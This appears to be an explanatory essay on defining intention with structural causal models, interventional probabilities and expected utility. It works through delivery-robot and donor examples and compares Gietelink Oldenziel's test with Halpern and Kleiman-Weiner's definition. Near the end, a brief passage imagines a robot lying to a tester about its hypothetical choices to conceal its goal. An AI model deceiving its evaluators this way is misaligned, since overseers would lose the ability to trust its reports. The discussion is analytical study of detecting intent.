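# Defining intention in structural causal models with interventional probabilities

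## What are interventional probabilities, and what kind of intention is being defined?

To intend an outcome, in the sense that matters most to ethics and law, is to act in order to bring it about. A structural causal model describes mathematically how some quantities depend on others, and lets its user calculate what would happen if someone changed one of them. Over the past decade, several researchers have tried to define intention inside such models. The models were invented to answer causal questions, but Compagno and Zennaro (2026) argue in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* that the same models can answer teleological ones, meaning questions about what an action was for.

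Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow and also wets the path beside the flower bed. She knows that her watering will do both, yet most people would say that she means the plants to grow and does not mean to wet the path. Foresight and causation together are therefore not enough to identify what she intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, suggests asking what she would do if an outcome were guaranteed. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, but a guarantee that the path would be wet would give her no reason to stop.

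To make this precise, we need a way to work out what would happen if Alice acted differently, and a measure of how much she would like the result.

### Structural causal models

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) divide the variables of a causal model into two groups. Exogenous variables are background conditions whose values come from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that gives its value as a function of other variables. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so once the exogenous variables have values, the equations can be solved in order and have exactly one solution. A *setting* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it a "context") assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and a probability distribution specifies how likely each setting is.

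In Alice's case, the background is the weather. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of week: four rainy, five dry, and one in which frost stops all growth. The equation for growth is then "the plants grow if there is no frost and either it rains or Alice waters".

Ward and colleagues leave the equation for Alice's watering blank. In their structural causal *influence* model, some endogenous variables are decisions and others measure utility. The agent fills in the missing equation by choosing a *policy*, a rule that fixes its action for each thing it may observe. Alice can see rain but cannot foresee frost, so she can adopt the policy "water when it isn't raining" but not "water unless frost is coming". A setting and a policy together determine the value of every variable, so the only uncertainty left is which setting is actual. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations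 for Causal Reasoning* takes the same arrangement from Leonard Savage, who treated the consequence of an act as a deterministic function of the act and the state of the world.

A model of this kind can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Definitions of intention usually use the agent's beliefs, because what people intend depends on what they think their actions will do.

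### Intervening is not observing

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Imposing action a in this way is written do(a). The *interventional probability* of a goal G, written P(G | do(a)), is the total probability of the settings in which G occurs when a is imposed. If something made Alice water every week, her plants would grow in both rainy and dry weeks, so P(growth | do(water)) = 0.9. If something stopped her from ever watering, they would grow only in rainy weeks, so P(growth | do(not water)) = 0.4.

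The ordinary conditional probability P(G | a), by contrast, is the share of cases with a in which G also happened. Suppose that Alice waters her plants whenever it isn't raining, and a friend records the results in a diary. Alice waters in six of the ten kinds of week, and the plants grow in five of those six, about 83%. In the other four it rains, she doesn't water, and the plants always grow. In the diary, watering looks bad for the plants (83% against 100%), although imposing it would raise the chance of growth from 40% to 90%. The two comparisons disagree because rain affects both Alice's decision and the plants' growth. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*. Competent agents often produce records like this, since they tend to act when things would otherwise go badly.

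The standard illustration is medical. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with the do-notation, discusses these recovery counts for a drug in *Simpson's Paradox* (2011):

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Overall the patients who took the drug did better, but men did worse with it and so did women. The reason is that men recover more often whatever they take, and three quarters of the patients who took the drug were men. To get the interventional probability, one keeps the rates within each sex and weights them by the share of men and women in the whole group, which is half and half:

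P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

The conditional probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the reverse of the interventional ones. The interventional calculation assumes that sex is the only confounder, which cannot be confirmed from the table. Pearl keeps the same counts but supposes that the two subgroups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, and that the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. In that case the combined row gives the right answer, and the doctor should prescribe the drug. The same data therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which causal model is true. For the same reason, the verdicts of any definition of intention that uses P(G | do(a)) are always relative to a causal model.

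Intention is defined with interventional probabilities because an action can be correlated with a goal without helping to bring it about. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a clear example. A background variable U equals 1 with probability p, X and Y both copy U, and X has no effect on Y. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p. An agent that understood this model and wanted Y would therefore have no reason to set X, yet a definition based on P(Y | X) would wrongly count setting X as a good way of pursuing Y. Gietelink Oldenziel's *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, which treats intention as a relation between an agent and a goal, accordingly ranks the agent's possible actions by P(G | do(a)).

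### Holding an outcome fixed

Alice's guarantee calls for something more elaborate than a single intervention. In the situation she has to imagine, she does not water, and yet the plants do whatever they would have done if she had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give this a definite meaning. Write a for the action the agent actually takes, a′ for an alternative, and O for the outcome variable of interest. Then, for each setting:

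1. Impose a, solve the equations, and note the value of O.
2. Go back to the same setting and impose a′ instead.
3. Replace the equation for O with the value noted in step 1, and solve for everything else.

The noted value can differ from one setting to the next. If Alice never waters but growth is held at what her actual policy would have given, the plants grow in the rainy and dry weeks but still fail in the frosty week. So "guaranteed to grow" is slightly loose, because the plants are only guaranteed to do *as well as they would have with her watering*, which here means growing nine times in ten.

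Medical statisticians use a closely related construction to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* distinguishes the "controlled" direct effect, where the intermediate variable is set to a constant, from the "natural" direct effect, where it takes the value it would have had without the treatment. The counterfactual for intention resembles the natural version in that it uses the value a variable would have under a course of action the agent is not taking.

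Nobody can observe such a situation, because it combines the results of two incompatible actions in one setting. Heckerman and Shachter similarly note that a smoker who quits will never know for sure what would have happened otherwise. The answer has to come from the equations, which is one reason to use a structural causal model here rather than just a list of each action's success rates.

### Expected utility

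The remaining ingredient is a measure of what the agent wants. A utility function assigns a number to each complete way that things could turn out, and the expected utility of an action or policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the settings:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over all settings s,

where U(a, s) is the utility of what happens when the agent does a in setting s. This average, too, is an interventional quantity. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) sets out the general rule that the expected value of Y with X imposed differs from the mean of Y among cases that merely happen to have X, whenever the two have a common cause that nobody has controlled for.

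Suppose Alice values growth at 5 and the effort of watering at −1. Watering whenever it isn't raining gives her 0.9 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.9. Watering every week gives 3.5, never watering gives 2.0, and watering only in the rain gives even less. If we hold growth fixed at what her actual policy would produce, never watering gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 3.9, so she no longer has a reason to water. If we instead hold the wetness of the path fixed, never watering still gives only 2.0, because she doesn't care about the path and the plants still go dry. This matches the everyday judgment that Alice intends to make the plants grow but doesn't intend to wet the path.

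Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly assume that an agent such as Alice maximises expected utility, and they use this assumption to determine what the agent *would* have done. If an agent chooses out of habit, or badly, the calculation shows only which option would have been better for it.

### Three senses of "intention"

The word "intention" also has several uses, and a definition that suits one may fail for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three. Alice has an intention for the future if she intends to water the plants next Thursday, even if she has done nothing about it yet. She may also water them intentionally, rather than by accidentally knocking the can over. And she may water them *with the intention of* making them grow. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opens *Intention* (1957) with much the same division. She thought it implausible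 that the word simply has three meanings, and later philosophers have put a good deal of work into finding what unites the three uses.

A single act can be intentional in one sense but not in another. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He knows the water is poisoned, but he has no wish to harm the people inside and is only doing his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons them intentionally even though he does not intend the harm. Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she holds that his reply, that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, is not an answer of the right kind. One can therefore argue about whether he poisons the household *intentionally*, but it is much harder to maintain that he pumps *with the intention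 of* poisoning anyone.

Most of the causal definitions are about the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that theirs is, and they set aside intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separately define whether the agent intended to perform the action and whether, in performing it, the agent intended a given outcome. Their condition for intending the action is fairly undemanding. The agent must have had at least one alternative, and no alternative can have had a higher expected utility. They use the fixed-outcome counterfactual to define whether the agent intended the outcome.

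*A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (2021) gives a causal account of acting intentionally. It proposes that people judge an agent to have done X intentionally to the extent that X depended causally on how much the agent wanted X to happen, or not to happen. This is a hypothesis about how people use the word, supported by studies of their judgments, whereas the proposals about outcomes have a different aim.

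Anscombe also puts a condition on the third sense: someone who does P in order that Q must treat "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. So Alice cannot water the plants in order to make them grow while accepting that, if she waters them, they won't. This condition fits causal models unusually well because it links the intention to what the agent believes would follow from the action, and a causal model can represent such beliefs. The condition does not cover whether the intention itself causes the action, or how an agent commits to a future plan.

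### A delivery robot

Alice's case is easy because she does not care about the path. A better test has a side effect that matters to the agent, and outcomes that are uncertain whatever the agent does.

A delivery robot has a parcel for a customer. It can take the main road, take the side road, or stay where it is. There are ten equally likely settings, which one can think of as combinations of traffic, weather and who is sleeping lightly. The parcel arrives in settings 1–9 by the main road and in settings 1–6 by the side road. The robot's noise wakes a neighbour in settings 1–8 on the main road, but only in setting 1 on the side road. If the robot stays, the parcel never arrives and the neighbour sleeps. Delivery is worth 10 to the robot, and waking the neighbour is worth −1.

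| Settings | Probability | Main road | Side road | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | parcel arrives, neighbour wakes | parcel arrives, neighbour wakes | neither |
| 2–6 | 0.5 | parcel arrives, neighbour wakes | parcel arrives | neither |
| 7–8 | 0.2 | parcel arrives, neighbour wakes | neither | neither |
| 9 | 0.1 | parcel arrives | neither | neither |
| 10 | 0.1 | neither | neither | neither |
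| **Probability of delivery** | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Probability of waking the neighbour** | | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | 9 − 0.8 = **8.2** | 6 − 0.1 = **5.9** | **0** |

The robot knows everything in this table except which setting it is in. Because it cannot see the setting before it chooses, its choice carries no information about the setting, so there is no confounding like that in the diary of Alice's watering. The table gives interventional probabilities, P(G | do(a)), and a long record of robots choosing without seeing the setting would show the same frequencies.

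The robot takes the main road, which scores 8.2 against 5.9 and 0 for the other options. It knows that this action is the most likely to deliver the parcel and also, by a wide margin, the most likely to wake the neighbour. Which of the two outcomes does it intend, and does the answer depend on the setting? In setting 1 the side road would also have delivered the parcel, and in setting 10 the parcel does not arrive.

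## Does choosing the action most likely to achieve a goal show that the agent intends it?

Choosing the action most likely to achieve an outcome does not show that the agent intends the outcome. For the delivery robot, taking the main road is the most likely way both to deliver the parcel and to wake the neighbour, so by this test it would intend both, although it would rather let the neighbour sleep. Gietelink Oldenziel's Intentional Agency Experiment begins with the same comparison of probabilities, but after the agent has chosen, a tester tells it that its action would fail and watches what it does next.

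The proposal is short and informal. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, lists it among 28 posts that attendees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summer fellows programme wrote on 10 July 2018, when they had one day to write up their ideas. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to discern the intentions of a very intelligent and possibly malicious agent with every incentive to hide them, but for the experiment he asks the reader to imagine only a small, guileless robot.

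### The procedure

The experiment needs a causal model W of the world, an agent R with possible actions a₁, …, aₙ, and a goal G, which is some variable in W taking a particular value.

1. Find the action that makes G most likely. This is a_best, the action for which P(G | do(a_best)) ≥ P(G | do(a_i)) for every available action a_i.
2. Ask R to choose. If R chooses anything else, stop: R does not have goal G.
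3. If R chooses a_best, call that choice A1. Tell R that P(G | A1) = 0, meaning that this action would not bring about G, and let R change its mind.
4. Find the next-best action among those that remain. If R does not choose it, stop. If R does, say that this action would fail too, and continue down the list.

Each round that R passes counts towards a greater degree of agency, on a scale from rocks through ants to humans and beyond.

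For delivery, the robot's list is, in order, main road, side road, stay. The robot takes the main road and passes the first round. The tester then announces that the main road would not get the parcel there. The main road is now worth −0.8, because the robot would still risk waking the neighbour, while the side road is still worth 5.9, so the robot switches to the side road and passes again. If the tester rules out the side road as well, the robot stays where it is. It passes this round too, but only trivially, because staying is the only action left on the list and no action has any chance of delivering the parcel.

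For waking the neighbour, the list has the same order, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so the robot again passes round one. The tester then announces that the main road would wake nobody. An agent that intended to wake the neighbour would have to switch to the side road. The robot fails because it keeps to the main road, which has just become more attractive.

| What the tester announces | Main road | Side road | Stay | The robot's choice |
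|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0 | Main road |
| The main road would not deliver | −0.8 | 5.9 | 0 | Side road |
| Neither road would deliver | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | Stay |
| The main road would wake nobody | 9 | 5.9 | 0 | Main road |

So the repetition helps show which outcome the robot intends, which a single comparison cannot do. The tester tells the robot, roughly in the words of Anscombe's condition, "But if P, Q won't happen". The robot gives up the main road when Q is delivery but still takes it when Q is waking the neighbour.

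### Why a pattern and not a score

Gietelink Oldenziel takes intention to be a pattern of counterfactuals, not a yes-or-no property or a number. The pattern describes what the agent would do if its action failed, if the next one failed as well, and so on. The robot's pattern for delivery is to take the main road, take the side road if the main road fails, and stay if both fail. Its pattern for waking the neighbour is to take the main road, and still take it if that wakes nobody.

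A score that only counts the rounds passed can miss evidence of what the robot intends. Suppose we change the example so that the side road has a toll of 7, which makes taking it worth −1.1 to the robot. When the tester announces that the main road would not deliver the parcel, the robot now stays at home. It has passed one round for delivery, the same number as for waking the neighbour. But it dropped the main road once the road became useless for delivery, whereas hearing that the road would wake nobody did not change its choice. This difference is evidence that the robot was driving in order to deliver the parcel.

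The stopping rule in step 4 has the same weakness. It ends the experiment whenever R fails to pick the next-best action, whether R has stopped choosing A1 or still chooses it. Recording which happened would be a clear improvement.

### Information or a changed model?

Gietelink Oldenziel introduces "P(G | A1) = 0" as a piece of information, although he adds that it is counterfactual. The experiment fails if the robot treats it as ordinary information. The main road fails to deliver only in setting 10, so a robot that learned that the main road would fail today, and treated this as evidence, would conclude that it was in setting 10. The side road fails in that setting too, so all three options would be worth 0, and even a robot that cared a great deal about the parcel would have no reason to try the side road.

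The announcement has to change the model instead. The tester replaces the equation for delivery with one in which the parcel does not arrive if the robot takes the main road, and otherwise arrives exactly when it would have before. The ten settings keep their probabilities and the side road still delivers in six of them, so the robot switches. Ward and colleagues allow interventions like this, which replace an equation with another function and not just a constant. In one of their examples, a system recommends videos and can hold a user's attention with addictive content. They intervene on the rule for what the user watches, so that this imaginary user watches only videos that match their taste.

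The change must also be narrow. In reply to a reader, Gietelink Oldenziel explains that R should imagine the action going ahead while an omnipotent being prevents G at the last possible moment, and should assume nothing else about the world. Suppose the customer's dog barks whenever a parcel arrives, and the robot has no interest in the dog. If the tester says that taking the main road would not make the dog bark, the robot may infer that no parcel would arrive and switch to the side road. It would then pass a round for a goal it doesn't have. If the omnipotent being only silences the dog on the doorstep, the parcel still arrives and the robot has no reason to switch.

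Gietelink Oldenziel accepts that people and sophisticated robots will usually read extra facts into the question, and that nobody can get a real agent to consider a perfectly clean counterfactual. He defends the idealisation by comparing it to economists' practice of holding all else equal. This is a fair defence of a definition, but when a real agent changes its action, someone still has to find out what the agent inferred from the announcement.

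It also matters whether an intervention comes before or after the agents select their policies. For causal games, which are causal models containing the decisions of one or more agents, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls these *pre-policy* and *post-policy* interventions. In its example of a post-policy intervention, someone forces a worker to go to university, but a firm's hiring system has no information about this and keeps using its existing rule. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose and may adapt to it.

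The intervention in round two of the experiment must be pre-policy, meaning that the robot knows about it before choosing its decision rule. If the tester secretly blocked the main road after the robot had decided, the robot would set off as usual, and the tester would learn nothing about its goals. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* represents the difference between interventions made before and after the decision by adding variables for the equations themselves and for the agents' decision rules. A change to the equation for delivery can then affect both the rule the robot adopts and whether the parcel arrives.

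*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to cases where only some agents can see an intervention. This extension is necessary once the experiment involves a second person. If the customer also heard that the main road was useless, she might collect the parcel herself. The robot could then sensibly stay at home, and it would fail round two even though it still aimed to get her the parcel.

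### Outcomes that no action affects

Because the inequality uses "≥", every action counts as best for an outcome the agent cannot influence. For example, nothing the robot does affects whether the sun shines tomorrow, so any action it takes satisfies the inequality for both sunshine and rain.

If the robot is indifferent to the weather, round two corrects the mistake, because learning that the main road would prevent sunshine doesn't change its choice. But suppose sunshine is worth 20 to the robot. The sun has a 0.7 chance of shining whatever the robot does, which adds 14 to the value of every option. The robot still takes the main road, because of the parcel. Now the tester announces that the sun will not shine if the robot takes the main road. The main road is then worth 8.2 and the side road is still worth 19.9, so the robot switches. When the tester rules out sunshine on the side road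 as well, the robot stays at home, which is worth 14. It has passed every round, so by the experiment's rule it took the main road with the intention of making the sun shine.

This is absurd, and it happens because the tester changed the model to give the robot a power over the weather that it does not have, then observed how the robot used it. Any agent that wants an outcome can pass such a test, even if it cannot affect that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition avoids this problem. Under their definition, an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a given setting if the outcome there is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

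One could patch the experiment by requiring a_best to be strictly better than at least one alternative in the original model. Requiring it to be strictly better than every alternative would be too demanding, because if two roads to the customer were equally reliable, neither would be better than the other, and the robot could never count as intending to deliver.

### Costs and competing goals

The stopping rule in round one can exclude a goal that the agent has. Suppose that waking the neighbour is worth −5 to the robot instead of −1. The main road is now worth 9 − 0.8 × 5 = 5, the side road 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 5.5, and staying 0, so the robot takes the side road. Its only reason to go out is to deliver the parcel. But the side road is not the action most likely to deliver it, so the experiment stops in round one with the result that the robot lacks the goal of delivery. This happens for any cost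 of waking the neighbour between about 4.3 and 60.

The robot also fails the test for the goal of letting the neighbour sleep, because staying at home would certainly achieve that. The side road is a compromise between two aims and isn't the best action for either.

A defender could try a combined goal, "the parcel arrives and the neighbour sleeps". Both happen together with probability 0.1 on the main road, 0.5 on the side road and 0 at home, so the cautious robot passes round one for the combination. This goal describes quite well what the robot is after. However, the tester has to think of the right combination beforehand, and in a less simple case the agent may be trading off many things at different rates. It is also still odd to conclude that the robot intends the combination but lacks the goal of delivering the parcel.

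Round two has a problem when an agent has several goals that all favour the same action. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. None of these benefits would be enough on its own to make her give. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6. If the tester tells her there will be no tax deduction, she still gives, because the other two benefits are worth 8. By the experiment's rule, she did not intend to get the deduction. Ward and colleagues count all three benefits as intended, which seems right, since each is part of her reason for giving. She also receives the charity's newsletter, which she did not intend. The experiment treats the deduction and the newsletter alike, because removing either one alone leaves her decision unchanged.

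### False beliefs and near misses

W is supposed to be the world, and R may be wrong about it. If the robot has an old map that gives a 95% chance of delivery by the side road and only 50% by the main road, it takes the side road in order to deliver the parcel. But in the true model the chance of delivery is 60% by the side road and 90% by the main road, so the robot fails round one.

Mistakes can also make an agent look as though it intends something it does not. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues retell, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Hitting the pedestrian was a very effective way to kill the uncle, but Louis did not know this and did not hit him for that purpose. Ward and colleagues conclude that the causal model has to represent the agent's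 own beliefs. The experiment can do the same by ranking actions according to R's probabilities, but the tester then has to know what R believes before deciding which action counts as best.

Gietelink Oldenziel foresees some of these difficulties: R might be irrational, know less than everything about W, or be unable to compute the answer. He suggests letting the experiment continue when R picks an action close to the best, and perhaps giving R a set amount of time to think. He doesn't say how close the action must be, and the margin is hard to choose. For the cautious robot to pass round one for delivery, the tester must accept an action that falls short by 0.3. But with that margin, the original robot would pass as intending to wake the neighbour, because in round two the best remaining option is the side road, at 0.1, and the main road, now at 0, is close enough. To avoid this, the tester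 must also require R to give up an action once it has failed, however small the loss from keeping it.

### Rocks, ants and liars

The experiment is meant to answer a sceptic who sees no real difference between an ant that seeks out sugar and a rock that seeks out low ground. Gietelink Oldenziel answers that the rock has no possible actions. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, objected that the procedure doesn't establish this, because it assumes a list of actions and then checks which of them the agent performs. It can't distinguish a rock that could float or roll, and "decides" to roll, from a rock that can only roll. Vaniver thinks people settle such questions by looking at how things are built, for example by seeing that a rock has no machinery for floating.

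The objection is correct but limited, and the number of available actions affects the result. A rock with no actions is never tested. If its only action is "roll", then rolling is trivially its best action for any goal, so the rock passes round one for every goal.

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "action" only makes sense within a suitably coarse-grained model. In a sufficiently detailed deterministic model, humans have no actions either. By an action he means a potential action, which an agent puts forward when asked to consider a hypothetical world. He said that nobody can ask a rock or an ant to do this.

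That last concession is awkward because his scale places the ant above the rock. Vaniver pointed out that an ant has sensors, so one can investigate how it would behave if it met different stimuli. But a thermostat also responds to its surroundings, and it surely does not think about alternative worlds. If having actions requires thinking about hypotheticals, the ant and the thermostat have none, like the rock, but if it only requires responding differently to different environments, the thermostat has them. Later work leans towards the second option. Ward and colleagues, drawing on *Discovering Agents*, treat an agent as a system that would adapt its policy to relevant changes in its environment. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would roll downhill whatever the consequences, but someone still has to decide which variables in the model are the agent's decisions.

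For the ant, the post replaces the question with a physical test. To find out whether an ant is heading for a source of sugar or just wandering, an observer checks whether it moves towards the sugar. If it does, the observer blocks its route and watches whether it tries to get round. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that people test for agency like this in everyday life.

The substitute must be used carefully. If the ant climbs over the obstacle and gets to the sugar, he says, the tester should conclude only that the obstacle was a poor way of making P(G | A1) = 0, not that the ant chose a different action. This is reasonable, since the original route evidently still worked. But the tester must then know independently what counts as the same route and whether that route is really closed. The opposite problem arises if the ant keeps pushing against a barrier. It may not be after the sugar, or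 it may not have registered that the way is shut. In the second case, the change has not yet affected its decision, so round two hasn't properly begun.

Gietelink Oldenziel also admits that the model fails if an agent knows about the test and tries to deceive the tester. Suppose a robot's only aim is to wake the neighbour, and it chooses the main road. The tester asks which road it would take if the main road woke nobody. It would really take the side road, but it answers "the main road", so the tester clears it of intending to wake the neighbour. Because the question is hypothetical, the robot loses nothing by lying. If the tester actually silenced the main road, the robot could keep up the pretence only by giving up a real 0.1 chance of waking the neighbour, though a patient agent might willingly do that. The procedure is therefore least reliable for deceptive agents, the kind that prompted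 it.

### The missing premise

Another commenter, Worley, raised a more basic doubt about the step from "R did not choose a_best" to "R does not have goal G". This step needs an assumption that connects R's choices to its goals, perhaps one about how R works, and the mathematics of the post doesn't contain one. Worley suspected that a general impossibility result prevented the inference, and cited *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which shows that one cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans.

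Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the step is part of a definition, so nobody can reject it within the model. Someone who finds that it does not match their intuitions can propose a better model. He thought it unlikely that an impossibility result would rule out every such model, because humans recognise agency in practice.

He is right that a definition needs no proof, but he wants this one to capture something people already mean by intention, and the cautious robot shows that it can fail to. The step is sound for an agent that knows W, always maximises expected utility, and cares about only one outcome. Suppose that R is such an agent, with a utility of 1 if G happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of an action a is then P(G | do(a)), so R will choose a_best, and it will keep choosing the best remaining action each time the tester rules one out. Failing a round would therefore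 show that an agent of this kind lacked the goal. The cautious robot and the donor both care about more than one thing, so their expected utilities do not reduce to the probability of any single outcome. The robot with the old map may care only about delivery, but the probabilities it maximises are not those of W.

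## How did Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention with beliefs and utilities?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base their definition on the agent's own beliefs and everything it values, rather than on the true probability of a single outcome. They ask whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been certain to happen regardless. Intention is all or nothing under this definition, unlike blameworthiness, which they define in the same paper as a matter of degree.

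The agent's beliefs and values make up its *epistemic state*, written (Pr, K, u). K is a collection of causal settings, each pairing a causal model with a setting of its background variables, so an agent can be unsure about the equations as well as the traffic. Pr is the probability the agent gives each causal setting before it acts, and u is its utility function. The delivery robot is certain of its equations, so its K has ten members with probability 0.1 each. For the robot with the old map, Pr contains the map's probabilities, so we can identify what it was trying to do even though it was wrong about the roads.

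An act must also be a choice to count as intended. On this account, a person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure, because they have no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the same reasoning to Donald Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident, and they argue that he had no other option at that moment. For someone who acts with a gun to his head, the answer depends on whether the model includes the option of refusing and being shot. These judgments therefore depend heavily on the list of available actions, which the modeller has to supply.

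### Making an outcome certain

The definition compares the chosen action a with the members of a *reference set*, REF(a), which contains one or more alternatives and never a itself. Write EU(a′; X as under a) for the expected utility of an alternative a′ when every variable in the set X keeps, setting by setting, the value that a would have given it. The agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is all or part of some set X that meets two conditions:

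**Guarantee:** EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; X as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).

**Minimality** requires that EU(a) > EU(a′; Y as under a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every set Y that leaves out at least one member of X.

In words, if the variables in X were guaranteed to turn out as they do under a, some alternative would be at least as good as a, but this would not be true if the guarantee covered fewer of those variables. The first condition is the *guaranteed-outcome test* from the example of Alice's watering.

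For the robot, which takes the main road and expects 8.2, let the reference set contain both of the other options.

| What stays as it would be on the main road | Side road | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.9 | 0 |
| Delivery | 8.9 | 9 |
| Waking the neighbour | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Both | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Both alternatives have an expected utility above 8.2 once delivery is certain, but neither does without any guarantee. Delivery on its own therefore meets both conditions, so the robot intends to affect it. Making the waking certain gives the robot no reason to change its plans.

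The last row shows why minimality matters. With both outcomes fixed, the alternatives are worth exactly 8.2, so the pair passes the guarantee condition. Without minimality, the robot would therefore count as intending both to deliver and to wake the neighbour. But delivery alone passes the condition, so the pair isn't minimal. Sunshine, which caused trouble for the Intentional Agency Experiment, isn't intended either, because fixing the weather at what it would have been anyway changes none of the numbers.

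### Several reasons at once

The donor example from the previous section shows why the definition has to consider sets of variables rather than only single ones. Her three benefits are worth 4 each and the donation costs her 6, so giving is worth 6 and not giving is worth 0. Her reference set contains only not giving. If one of the benefits were certain anyway, not giving would be worth 4 and she would still give, but if two were certain, not giving would be worth 8 and she would keep her money. Every pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and since each benefit belongs to a pair, she intends all three. The charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her, belongs to no minimal set, because removing it from any set does not change the comparison.

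In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is to have lunch with Sibella. He wants both dead and assigns 50 units of utility to each death, but he would lose 200 by going to jail. If either were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, provided he puts his chance of jail below one in four. Under a test that considers each death separately, he would therefore intend neither.

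Minimality also distinguishes an outcome that is a reason for acting from one that is only a bonus. Suppose that another donor values helping people at 10 and the free tote bag at 1, and that giving costs her 3, so giving is worth 8. If the help were certain, not giving would be worth 10, so help is a minimal set by itself and the bag is in none. If giving cost her only 0.5, giving would be worth 10.5, and she would still give for the bag even if the help were certain. The minimal set would then contain both help and the bag, so she would intend both. This seems sensible, because the bag counts as intended when its value alone exceeds the cost of giving.

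The definition treats combinations oddly. The first donor intends to affect each pair of benefits but not the set of all three, because any set containing all three also contains a pair that is enough. Few people would say that she intends each pair but not all three together. Anyone who uses the definition should probably consider its verdicts one variable at a time.

A more serious problem arises when one valued outcome causes another. In an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which get her a job. Studying has a utility of -1, and the grades and the job have a utility of 10 each, so studying gives her a total of 19. If the job were certain, not studying would give her only 10. If the grades were certain, she would also get the job, and not studying would give her 20. The grades are therefore a minimal set on their own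 and the job is in no minimal set, so under the definition she does not intend to get a job.

They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades and attaching the value to that variable. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, since each alone gives her a utility of 10 and both give her 20, so she intends to get the job after all.

The remedy works, but it shows how much depends on the choice of variables. Suppose that the student in the original model did not care about grades. Studying would be worth 9 and a guaranteed job without studying would be worth 10, so she would intend to get the job. If she then came to value good grades for their own sake, she would no longer intend to get the job in that model, even though she wanted it just as much as before. That is hard to accept as a fact about her intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner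 acknowledge that intention depends on the model, and the choice of variables also decides one of their results about the trolley problem.

### From affecting a variable to bringing about a value

A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation may kill him, and it does. She operated in order to affect whether he lived, but she certainly did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add two conditions for intending to bring about a particular value, O = o, as opposed to merely affecting O:

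1. The agent gives some positive probability to a causal setting in which a produces o.
2. Among all the values of O that a might produce in this sense, none has a higher expected utility than o.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) calls a causal setting *possible* if the agent gives it a probability above zero, and calls an outcome *feasible* under an action in a setting if the action produces it there. An intended outcome has to be feasible in at least one possible setting. This recovers a weak form of Anscombe's condition, since an agent that is certain its action won't produce an outcome cannot act with the intention of producing it.

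On the main road, the parcel may or may not arrive. With the robot on that road, certain arrival is worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and certain failure is worth −0.8, so the robot intends the parcel to arrive. It has this intention whichever setting is actual, even setting 10, where the parcel will not arrive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this notion prospective because the conditions refer only to what the agent believed and wanted beforehand.

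The requirement that o be the *best* possible value is harder to defend. Under these conditions, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is a better word, both here and for a doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of complete remission. They claim only that their definition fits ordinary usage well when the action is deterministic or nearly so, and they suggest that an account of hoping might include all the reasonably good outcomes.

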